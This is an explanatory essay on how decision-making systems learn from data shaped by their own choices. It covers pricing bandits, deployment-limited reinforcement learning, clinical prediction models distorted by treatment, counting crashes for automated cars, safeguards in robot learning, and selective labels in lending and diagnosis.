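Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s. A seller who doesn't know how demand responds to price learns only from the prices it charges. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) treated this as a choice between slot machines with unknown payoffs and asked whether a seller who experiments optimally will eventually learn the truth. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, report that a seller with a finite set of prices generally won't. Later economists extended the result to sellers who can charge any price in a range.

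This can happen because the optimal seller discounts future profit. Suppose profit next period counts for 0.9 of profit today, and trying another price costs 1 in expected profit. If the other price earns 1 more per period, switching to it is worth 9 in total from the next period on. A seller who gives this a 5% chance expects to gain only 0.45 from a trial, even if one trial would settle the question, so it is right not to experiment. One time in 20, it will then charge the wrong price forever. A seller that never learns the better price may therefore still be following a good decision rule, because finding out can cost more than the expected gain.

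Harrison and colleagues study a simpler case, in which a seller sets each price to maximize expected profit from the next customer and never experiments on purpose. In their example, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of exactly 1, the probability is 0.5 in both cases, so the seller can't learn which case is true from whether the customer buys.

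The seller charges exactly 1 when it assigns a probability of two-thirds to the less price-sensitive demand, 0.8 − 0.3p. Suppose it starts at one-half. If demand really is less price-sensitive, its belief rises toward two-thirds but never passes it, so the seller always gets stuck. If demand is more price-sensitive, the seller gets stuck half the time. At a price of 1 it earns 0.50 per customer, while the best price would earn 0.53 or 0.54. This small loss continues with every customer, and after 500 customers the total loss averages about the ideal profit from 27 customers.

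Small changes fix this. If the seller avoids all prices within 0.2 of the uninformative one, the total loss levels off at about 7 customers' worth of profit, even over 10,000 customers. If it charges an experimental price of 0.50 whenever its belief comes within 0.3 of two-thirds, the loss over 2,000 customers is about 4 customers' worth. Some sellers don't need a fix because they learn the truth quickly anyway, as in another example where the profit-maximizing price jumps over the uninformative one as beliefs change.

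These results assume that customers simply accept or refuse each price. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, buyers can refuse a price to influence later ones, and the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing. In the first period, it may even charge less than any buyer's valuation.

Long records at one price still have some value. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, consider banks that keep an interest rate fixed for long periods and so know the response to that rate well, but not to others. If demand is a straight line, the records fix one point on it and leave only the slope unknown. The smallest achievable loss over T periods then grows like log T, compared with √T for a seller without those records. The bank still has to vary its rate to learn the slope, and Keskin and Zeevi note that greedy pricing, which repeatedly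 fits the line and charges whatever price looks best, can fail to do so. A seller of several products has to vary its prices in several directions, because raising them all together would not separate their effects.

### Experiments with repeated deployment

*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) counts how many times a learner changes the policy that collects its data, and calls a learner deployment-efficient if it needs few changes. This matters when each new policy requires safety checks but can then easily collect a lot of data. Soft actor-critic (SAC) normally makes between 100,000 and a million changes on standard tasks.

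The researchers trained four simulated robots (an ant, a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker), starting from a random policy and allowing only five to ten deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 steps each. They repeatedly applied two offline methods, BCQ and BRAC, which keep the new policy close to recorded behavior, but both often made little or no progress. The researchers' own method, BREMEN, learned successful policies. It also stays close to the previous policy, but it trains on simulated experience from a learned model of the environment and begins each round with a noisy copy of the policy that collected the latest data.

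Caution alone doesn't explain the failures. SAC and another standard method, ME-TRPO, also struggled when the researchers limited their deployments, though neither keeps its policy close to old data. BREMEN's success also shows that staying close to the last policy can work when each round moves the policy a little further.

Su, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *MUSBO*, separate the two uses of uncertainty. Their learner collects data by choosing actions whose results it predicts badly, but when training the policy it gives less weight to simulated experience in those same areas, which the data covers poorly. They report better results than BREMEN with less data and fewer deployments.

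There is also a limit on how few deployments can be enough. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with H steps in which rewards and transitions are linear in d features. If each deployed policy always takes the same action in the same situation, the number of deployments must grow at least in proportion to d × H in the worst case. With ten features and 20 steps, that is on the order of 200. Policies that randomize need fewer, but still at least about

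H / log_d(N·H)

where N is the number of runs per deployment. Huang and colleagues give algorithms that nearly match these limits.

This happens because steps compound, as described earlier. A learner that doesn't know how to act well at step five can't collect useful data on step 15. Each deployment extends the known part of the task by roughly log_d(N·H) steps. With ten features (d), 50,000 runs (N) and 20 steps (H), that is about six steps, and ten times as many runs would add only one more. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment in several stages, where patients may drop out if an early stage doesn't work, leaving too few records of later stages. In such tasks, running the same policy for longer helps much less than changing it.

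In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) come closer to measuring the downside of caution over several rounds. They used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator of industrial control problems. In each round, they trained ten policies on all the data so far, ran each for 200 steps and added the results to the data. In one version, they also rewarded the policies for visiting different states from one another, except for one policy that they used to measure performance.

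The researchers tried two kinds of safety rule: hard limits that kept three control settings between 30 and 70, and a soft limit that penalized actions unlikely under the policies that had produced the data. Lower costs are better.

| Data or round | Hard limits, no diversity term | Hard limits, diversity term | Soft limit, no diversity term | Soft limit, diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 216.5 | 216.5 | 234.0 | 234.0 |
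| Round 1 | 203.5 | 204.3 | 199.8 | 198.7 |
| Round 2 | 194.0 | 190.6 | 197.4 | 197.0 |
| Round 3 | 189.2 | 186.5 | 196.8 | 194.0 |
| Round 4 | 188.9 | 182.7 | not run | not run |

With hard limits and no diversity term, progress had almost stopped by the fourth round, when the cost fell by 0.3. With the term, the cost fell by 3.8 in that round. The final costs differ by 6.2, but the standard errors are 4.8 and 1.2, so the evidence is suggestive at best. With the soft limit, the differences are even smaller. Najib and colleagues think this limit already encourages variety because it loosens as the recorded actions become more diverse.

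Even the version without the diversity term used ten policies to collect data, and some or all of the initial data came from random actions. A single cautious policy that starts from its own narrow records could stagnate sooner.

Few experiments measure stagnation directly. The 2025 results from Slivkins and colleagues and from *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* are proofs, and the deployment experiments change several things at once. A direct test would start with a good action that looks worse than it is in the early records, run the same rounds with and without pessimism, and count how often each learner returned to that action.

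### How learning can continue without deliberate exploration

The strongest evidence that learners don't always need to explore comes from tasks in which the situations vary. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves that a greedy learner choosing between two actions can have regret that grows only like log T, the best possible rate. The learner never tries an action just for information, but the cases vary enough that each action looks best often enough for both estimates to keep improving.

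Suppose half the faults occur on heavily loaded routers, coded +1, and half on lightly loaded ones, coded −1. Each repair has an unknown weight, and its benefit relative to some average is that weight times the router's code. If the software estimates a higher weight for reinstalling than for restarting, it reinstalls on heavily loaded routers and restarts lightly loaded ones. If it estimates a lower weight, it does the reverse. Either way, each repair is used on half the faults. Because a repair's weight is the same for both kinds of router, every record of that repair improves the estimate of its benefit on both, so a wrong estimate is eventually corrected.

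The general assumption is covariate diversity. For every possible vector u, it requires that

smallest eigenvalue of E[ XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ≥ λ₀ > 0

where X is the vector of features that describes a case. The indicator 1{…} keeps only the cases in which one action looks at least as good as the other when u is the difference between their estimated weights. The condition says that, however wrong the estimates are, those cases still vary in every direction. It follows that the learner chooses each action with probability at least λ₀/x²_max, where x_max is the largest possible length of X. In the router example, this minimum is one-half.

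*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) finds that, under similar diversity conditions, the greedy learner nearly matches the best regret rate any algorithm can achieve on the same problem, averaged over prior beliefs. Bastani and colleagues also cite a test by other researchers on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy learner had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. Exploration sacrifices some immediate performance, and it may bring little benefit where cases vary enough.

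But covariate diversity fails in a common situation, when one repair has an overall advantage that is the same for every router. The model then needs a feature that always equals 1, which violates the condition. If the software believes that reinstalling is worse by 0.5 overall, and load changes the comparison by only 0.2 in either direction, it never reinstalls. Variation between cases helps only if it is large enough to reverse the apparent ranking.

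A greedy learner's success also depends on the reward model it assumes. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learners succeed in linear problems with sufficiently varied contexts. If the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar rewards, it can fail on almost every problem, even with varied contexts, because it can infer too little about one kind of case from records of another. With more than two actions, Bastani and colleagues can guarantee success only with some probability.

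Safety limits can break the diversity condition where it would otherwise hold. For the routers coded +1 and −1, if the estimated weights differ by 0.2, a greedy learner reinstalls on half of them. But if the provider allows a reinstall only when the predicted advantage exceeds 0.3, the software restarts every router. Banning reinstalls on heavily loaded routers has the same effect if those are the only ones where reinstalling looks better. The proof requires each action to be available whenever it looks best, but a penalty for uncertainty rules out a poorly recorded action when it looks only slightly better.

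Bastani and colleagues also propose a test for whether natural variety is sufficient. Their Greedy-First algorithm starts without exploring and checks whether each action's records are varied enough for the estimates to converge at the expected rate. If they aren't, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm, though the operator can instead give up on the action. A provider could run the same check on a cautious policy to at least identify the actions it was no longer learning about.

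A policy can also collect data on actions that its own judgment would not select. If it chooses at random some of the time, it keeps recording every action it might take. Changing conditions can also help, as when shifts in demand lead a seller to charge new prices. If the remote restart system failed, the provider would have to reinstall for a day, producing records that its usual policy never would.

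*Tiered Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes a planned version with two groups of users. An exploring algorithm serves one group, and a pessimistic algorithm serves the other using the first group's data. Once the better action has enough records, the probability that the pessimistic algorithm picks a worse one falls rapidly. The number required grows with the logarithm of the number of decisions and with the inverse square of the gap between the actions. Pessimism works well here because the exploring group keeps supplying the missing records. The provider could explore on a set of test routers in the same way, as long as they fail in the same ways as its customers' routers.

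## When a safeguard prevents the outcome that would test the system

When a policy avoids an action, an engineer can at least see that the records contain few cases of it. Evidence can also be lost when a system enters a risky situation and a *safeguard*, a component that blocks or overrides an action, prevents the outcome. A driver who takes the wheel from an automated car has the same effect, as does a doctor who treats a patient after a computer's warning. The records then describe the system and its safeguard together, so they don't show what the system would have done alone.

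### How treatment hides risk

Suppose a hospital's model predicts which patients will have a dangerous drop in blood pressure. It flags 1,000 of 5,000 patients. Without treatment, 20% of the flagged patients and 8% of the others would have a drop. Doctors treat every flagged patient, and the treatment prevents three quarters of the drops. As a result, 50 flagged patients have a drop instead of 200, and the recorded rate for flagged patients is 5%.

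If the hospital retrains the model on these records and ignores the treatment, the new model will predict a 5% risk for such patients, lower than the risk of the patients nobody treated. Doctors who treat only patients with a predicted risk above 10% will stop treating this group. The next 1,000 such patients will have 200 events, 150 more than under the old model. Unlike the neglected repair in the earlier example, this error produces the data that can correct it, but only by harming patients. If the hospital always retrains on its latest records, the model will flag the group again, doctors will resume treatment, and the cycle can repeat.

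The original model also appears to get worse. The AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher risk score than one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In this example, it is 0.60 without treatment and 0.47 with it, although the model's predictions are the same.

The recorded rate of 5% has several possible explanations.

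| Risk without treatment | Share of events that treatment prevents | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 0% | 5% |

In the first row, the model and the treatment both work well. In the last row, the model greatly overestimates the risk and the treatment does nothing. More records of treated patients can't distinguish these cases, so the uncertainty comes from ambiguity rather than sampling error.

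A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the recorded rates, which is usually what hospitals want. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves in a simplified setting that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If 20% of flagged patients had the event before deployment, and 20% still have it after doctors act on the warnings, acting on them has made no difference.

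In some cases, a change in AUROC shows whether a model helped or did harm. If doctors previously treated nobody and now treat the high-risk group, a lower AUROC means that the model helped and a higher one means that it did harm. This result assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the mix of patients stays the same.

The opposite problem arises when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. ECMO may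 have improved enough by then to save these patients, but the hospital's records would not show it.

A model used to choose treatments can look more accurate while doing harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a long predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumors respond to it best. Their survival gets worse, which widens the gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumors and makes the model's predictions look better.

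### Evidence from hospitals

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured how much doctors' actions affected the apparent accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). The study covered about 77,000 adult hospitalizations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Some of those predictions came after doctors had already recognized sepsis, and excluding them lowered the AUROC to 0.47.

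The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the tests and treatments doctors ordered may have given the model information about what they suspected. In this case, the doctors' actions made the model look better than it was. The study did not test what would happen if the hospital retrained the model on its own results.

The evidence on retraining comes from simulation. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes how Akhil Vaid and colleagues used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two institutions to simulate what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that after one retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients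 it correctly leaves unflagged.

Using one model can also distort the data for another. In a second simulation, doctors first used a model that predicted kidney injury, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict deaths. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because preventing kidney injuries had also changed which patients died. When doctors used both kinds of model at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

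Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, added simulated treatments to the records of a published hospital model. As treatment became more common and more effective, the AUROC appeared to fall from 0.86 to 0.24. A hospital that trusted the lower figure might abandon a model whose score had dropped because the model was preventing so many events.

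### Estimating the risk without treatment

Ansari and colleagues correct the recorded rate using an estimate of how many events the model prevented. If A means that the model flagged a patient, the share of flagged patients who would have had the event without the model is

P(event | A) − E / P(A)

where P(event | A) is the recorded rate among flagged patients, P(A) is the share of patients flagged, and E is the change that the model caused in the overall event rate. In the example above, there were 150 fewer events among 5,000 patients, so E is −0.03. The formula gives 0.05 + 0.03/0.2, or 20%, which is the correct risk. The 8% rate for unflagged patients needs no correction if the model affects treatment only through its alerts.

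The hospital can't observe E directly. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors give it after deployment. The estimate can be sensitive to how well the treatment works. If the treatment prevents somewhere between 60% and 85% of events, a recorded rate of 5% is consistent with an untreated risk anywhere from 12.5% to 33%. In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. With real patients, the estimate of the treatment's effect must also account for every important difference between those who received it and those who didn't, and nobody can fully check this from the records.

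Adding treatment to the model as another feature is simpler, but it can make the predictions worse. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with danger and predict an even higher risk for patients whose treatment is working.

The hospital could instead withhold alerts for a random sample of patients. Withholding them for 5% of the 1,000 flagged patients would leave 50 untreated and cause seven or eight extra events on average. Ansari and colleagues warn that this becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or units to use the model or not. Such trials measure whether the model improves outcomes, but they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

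### How many trials a rare failure takes

Some failures are so rare that it takes an enormous number of trials to learn much about them, even with no safeguard in the way. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

p = 3/n

because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For example, 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 474 million miles.

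A car that is better than this threshold can easily fail the test. If its true rate is one fatal crash per 200 million miles, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A developer who wants a good chance of success needs a longer test that allows some crashes. The table shows the distance needed for an 80% chance of proving that a car is better than human drivers, assuming human drivers have exactly one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

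| Car's true rate per 100 million miles | Improvement over human drivers | Miles needed | Fatal crashes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 474 million | 1 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 630 million | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.9 billion | 12 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14 billion | About 120 |

The smaller the improvement, the more crashes the developer must record to distinguish it from luck. These distances also hold only if the car's failure rate stays the same. If a software update changes how the car drives, miles driven before the update may be weak evidence of how safe the new version is.

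### Automated driving

When automated cars were still at an early stage, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far they would need to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the US rate. That rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the answer was 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

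Most early testing also had a human driver ready to take over. Suppose test cars cover 300 million miles without a crash, but their drivers take over 1,000 times when they see danger. Without the drivers, the cars might have crashed anywhere from zero to 1,000 times. The distance driven is enough to certify the car and driver together, but we would still know almost nothing about how often the car would crash on its own.

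Developers try to narrow this range by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports the results for 6.1 million miles driven by Waymo, a company that now runs driverless taxis. It lists 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulation, so a count of real contacts would have left out more than half.

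A simulation has to assume how the other people on the road would have reacted. If it assumes that another driver would have braked in time, it may count a crash as a near miss. Small errors matter when the target rate is very low. In the example with 1,000 takeovers, suppose the simulation finds that none would have led to a fatal crash but is wrong about 1% of them. That makes ten fatal crashes in 300 million miles, more than three times the target rate. By the 3/n rule, showing that the simulation misses fewer than three in 1,000 would take about 1,000 takeovers with known outcomes and no misses, but a takeover prevents anyone from learning what would have happened without it.

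Without a human driver to intervene, the car's own crashes can be counted. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human drivers' crash rates in the same areas and found about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. This is good evidence of an improvement, and it was available sooner than evidence about deaths alone because serious injuries are more common. Even if nobody had died, 56.7 million miles could only have shown a death rate below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, which is several times the US average. So the claim that the cars prevent deaths depends partly on assuming that deaths fall along with injuries. Remote staff can also give the cars guidance, so the results describe the cars and the staff together.

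Regulators have also examined specific behaviors. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software in December. Nobody had been hurt, so the problem would not have appeared in injury statistics.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The company said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The human driver was simulated, so the comparison depends on assumptions about how quickly such a driver would have seen the child and braked.

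### Learning under overrides

Engineers can also use human interventions as training data. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot and stop it whenever it seemed unsafe. Their method raises an alarm when the robot nears a situation in which the person stopped it before. With 25 recorded stops, it can guarantee that the alarm misses, on average, at most 1/26 (about 4%) of future stops. The researchers also used the alarm to make a small drone fly more cautiously, and tested the drone in 30 flights.

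The guarantee concerns situations in which the person would stop the robot, which may differ from those that would end in a crash. Feldman and colleagues note that the person can intervene early and that the warnings will reflect how cautious that person is. If the robot then avoids every situation that triggers a warning, it collects no evidence about which stops were unnecessary.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) measures how much an automatic safeguard limits what a robot can do. The robot is a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving to a chosen position on a track. It makes a mistake if it leaves the track or the pole tilts too far. The researchers first trained a safety policy to keep the system stable, then trained a second policy to reach the goals. The safety policy took over when it predicted a mistake.

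The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a standard method without a safety policy. Much of the difference came from goals near the ends of the track, which the safety policy tended to keep the cart from reaching. The outermost goals were 2.16 meters from the center of the track, which ended at 2.4 meters.

The safeguard greatly reduced mistakes. Over 12 training runs of 500,000 steps each, the worst run had 27 mistakes and some had none. The strictest settings eliminated mistakes in every run, but the cart then reached very few goals. In a similar test with a simulated drone, the safeguard hardly reduced the number of goals reached, so its effect on performance depended on the task.

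All the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over. The researchers found signs that the safety policy had little training in those situations, and it stayed fixed while the other policy learned. They suggest continuing to train the safety policy on new data, which could also let the cart reach more goals.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, wanted the learned policy to perform well after the safeguard is gone. Their method, SAILR, uses a backup policy that is likely to stay safe from the usual starting point, such as braking to a stop. Let R(s,a) be the estimated risk of failure if the robot takes action a in state s and the backup policy takes over afterwards. The safeguard overrides the action if

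R(s,a) − R(s,backup) > η

where η is a small tolerance. Suppose the proposed action and the backup policy both carry a 30% risk. A safeguard with a fixed limit of 10% would override the action, although doing so wouldn't make the robot any safer. SAILR allows it, which lets the robot keep learning in places where the backup policy is no help.

During training, SAILR treats each override as the end of the run and gives the robot a penalty, so the robot learns to avoid actions that trigger the safeguard. If training succeeds to within an error of ε, the final policy's total reward without the safeguard falls short of any comparison policy's by at most

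2P / (1 − γ) + ε

where γ is the discount factor and P is the probability, weighted toward earlier steps, that the safeguard would override the comparison policy. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). If the safeguard would override the best policy 5% of the time, the robot could lose up to 10% of that maximum, plus ε. At 50%, the guarantee becomes meaningless. The loss arises because the best policy may pass through states that the safeguard never lets the robot explore.

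The final policy is also nearly as safe as the backup policy if the risk estimates aren't too low and η is very small. With γ at 0.99, an η of 0.001 could add ten percentage points to the bound on the risk of failure. The proof assumes that failure is permanent, that the robot earns no reward after failing, and that the safeguard always leaves it at least one permitted action.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, including a half-cheetah that had to run fast while keeping part of its body within a certain height range. With SAILR, the robot left this range far less often during training than it did with standard methods. In one version, a simple safeguard predicted the height after the next action and prevented every violation during training. When the researchers removed it, the robot was consistently unsafe. They think the safeguard probably left the robot with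 no permitted action in some states, so the robot couldn't learn how to avoid an override there. Robots trained with safeguards that planned several steps ahead stayed safe after those safeguards were removed.

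## Lending, hiring and testing: outcomes seen only after approval

In lending and hiring, the decision determines whether there is any outcome to record, whereas every patient in the hospital examples had an outcome, even if treatment had changed it. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. Researchers call outcomes *selective labels* when they are recorded only for cases that received a particular decision. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in 2017 using bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if the judge releases them.

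Suppose a bank earns $100 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $900 on each default, so lending pays only if more than 90% of borrowers repay. For one group of applicants, the bank's model predicts that 95% will repay, but the true figure is 85%. The bank lends to 1,000 of them, 150 default, and the bank loses $50,000. It will notice the loss and correct the model. For another group, the model predicts 85% and the true figure is 95%. The bank refuses all 1,000 applicants and misses a profit of $50,000, which its accounts don't show. The two errors are equally large, but the bank corrects only the one that led it to lend, as happened with the outdated estimates of router repairs.

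### Filling in outcomes for refused applicants

Lenders have long used *reject inference*, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and adding those estimates to the training data. There are several ways to do this:

- The bank can count every refused applicant as a default, which treats its earlier judgments as facts. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, report that a common approach in hiring software is to count everyone the firm didn't interview as someone it wouldn't have hired. They cite research showing that such methods tend to be more biased against racial minorities.
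- It can give approved applicants extra weight, using the importance weighting described earlier. This fails for any type of applicant that the bank never approved.
- It can fit a model to the approved applicants and use its predictions for the rest. The training set gets larger, but the added outcomes contain no new evidence, because they all come from the approved applicants.

Weighting and prediction both assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical in the bank's records. The bank approved 400, of whom 10% defaulted, so both methods predict that 60 of the other 600 would have defaulted. But if loan officers had met the applicants and turned away those whose businesses seemed to be failing, the true number might be 150, and the bank could not tell this from its records.

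### When doctors know more than the model

Hidden information of this kind can reverse a model's ranking of who is at risk, which is worse than shifting an average. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found such a reversal in the diagnosis of heart attacks and related emergencies. Doctors can confirm these conditions only with an invasive test, cardiac catheterization, so the diagnosis is available only for patients they chose to test. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, reveals some forms of the disease but not others.

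Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, and 50 of them have a form of the disease that the ECG can't detect. Doctors test 30 of these 50 because of their symptoms or blood results, along with 45 of the healthy patients. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, and 250 of them have the disease. Doctors test 900 of this group regardless of other signs.

| ECG | Disease among tested patients | Disease among untested patients |
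|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 of 75 (40%) | 20 of 925 (2%) |
| Abnormal | 225 of 900 (25%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG means higher risk, which is true for patients doctors chose to test but badly wrong for everyone else.

Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had been tested by catheterization. The models predicted which patients would have a stent or bypass operation. Among tested patients, the models' AUROC was between 0.740 and 0.770. For untested patients, the researchers checked the predictions against deaths and other major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance.

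Cardiac events are only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. But ECGs could predict these events. Models trained only on forms of the disease that show clearly on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310. A hospital can therefore avoid some of the damage by training its model on a diagnosis that the inputs can reveal. It can also follow up untested patients, as this study did, which is much easier to justify than giving random patients an invasive test.

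### Retraining on accepted applicants

Retraining only on the applicants that each model accepts can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which this retraining drives a model as far from the right answer as possible.

Every applicant in the example would repay. A feature x equals −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model predicts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and training sets the weight θ to a value from 0 to some maximum B. The lender approves anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%. If θ is zero, the model predicts 50% for everyone, so the lender approves all applicants. If θ is above zero, the lender approves only the 10% with x = 1.

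With outcomes for all applicants, the average loss (a standard penalty for assigning a low probability to what happened) would be

0.9 · ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 · ln(1 + e^(−θ))

This rises as θ increases, so the best choice is zero. But if the current θ is above zero, the lender has outcomes only for applicants with x = 1, and the loss on those records is

ln(1 + e^(−θ))

This falls as θ increases, so retraining moves θ straight to B. If B is 5, the model predicts a 0.7% chance of repayment for people who would all repay. Its loss is 0.007 on the lender's records and about 4.5 across all applicants. Because the model looks almost perfect on those records, the lender keeps refusing 90% of the applicants who would repay.

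The model in this example is unusually rigid. It can't raise its prediction for one group without lowering it for the other, so it can't correctly predict that everyone repays. The example shows how badly retraining can fail, but a more flexible model might do much better on the same records.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that also uses the features of refused applicants. For each of these applicants, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of repayment, and training uses whichever limit gives the larger loss. In the example, a lender that knows nothing about the refused group would set the limits at 0 and 1. If the model predicts at most 50% for this group, the larger loss comes from assuming that they would all have repaid. Including that loss restores the formula for all applicants, and the best θ is again zero.

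The paper actually uses a smooth approximation to the larger loss, which is easier to optimize and moves the answer to about 0.105. The predicted probability for the refused group is then 47%, close to the correct 50% but still below the cutoff, so the lender would refuse the same people. A method can limit prediction error without leading to any new approvals.

The limits become narrower under the smoothness assumption described earlier, that repayment changes gradually from one applicant to the next. The researchers tested this in a simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. Applicants' scores changed in response to the lender's predictions, and a penalty discouraged unequal approval rates for Black and white applicants. For refused applicants, the range of possible repayment rates narrowed to an average width of about 0.08. The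 method performed about as well as retraining with every outcome known, and its final model was closer to the one trained that way than any alternative was. Training on accepted applicants alone did worse, and adding records from earlier rounds made almost no difference.

That test assumed that the lender knew how quickly repayment could change between similar applicants. A lender can't learn this from records of accepted applicants, so the researchers also estimated it from 2,000 applicants approved at random, a sample equal to 2% of one round's applicants. The estimate was nearly twice the true value, which made the limits wider than necessary, but it was good enough to use in place of the true value. The average loss rose by only 0.001, from 0.336.

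### A certificate that allows for hidden differences

A bank may want to know whether one model predicts defaults better than another across all applicants. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that even unlimited records of approved applicants may not be enough to tell. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical in the records. The bank approved 250, and half of those defaulted. Model A predicts that everyone will repay and model B predicts that everyone will default, so each is wrong about 125 of the approved applicants.

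If all 750 refused applicants would have repaid, model A is wrong about 125 people in total and model B about 875. If they would all have defaulted, the numbers are the other way round. A check for missing support would find no problem, because the bank approved some applicants of this type. The ambiguity arises because the bank may have chosen them for reasons that are not in the records.

Mansouri resolves such cases by requiring a stated limit, Γ, on how much refused applicants can differ from approved ones with the same recorded features. The limit applies to the odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). If Γ is 2, the odds for refused applicants must lie between half and twice the odds for approved ones.

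Suppose that only 20% of the 250 approved applicants defaulted. Their odds of default are 0.25, and the limit gives these ranges:

| Γ | Default rate among refused applicants | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate | Is A certain to be better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 80% | Yes |
| 2 | 11% to 33% | 13% to 30% | 70% to 87% | Yes |
| 3 | 8% to 43% | 11% to 37% | 63% to 89% | Yes |
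| 8 | 3% to 67% | 7% to 55% | 45% to 93% | No |

Model A is certain to be better for any Γ below 6. The records don't show how large Γ could be, so someone has to judge whether the refused applicants could have had six times the odds of default. That question is much more specific than whether they were "similar", and a loan officer may be able to answer it.

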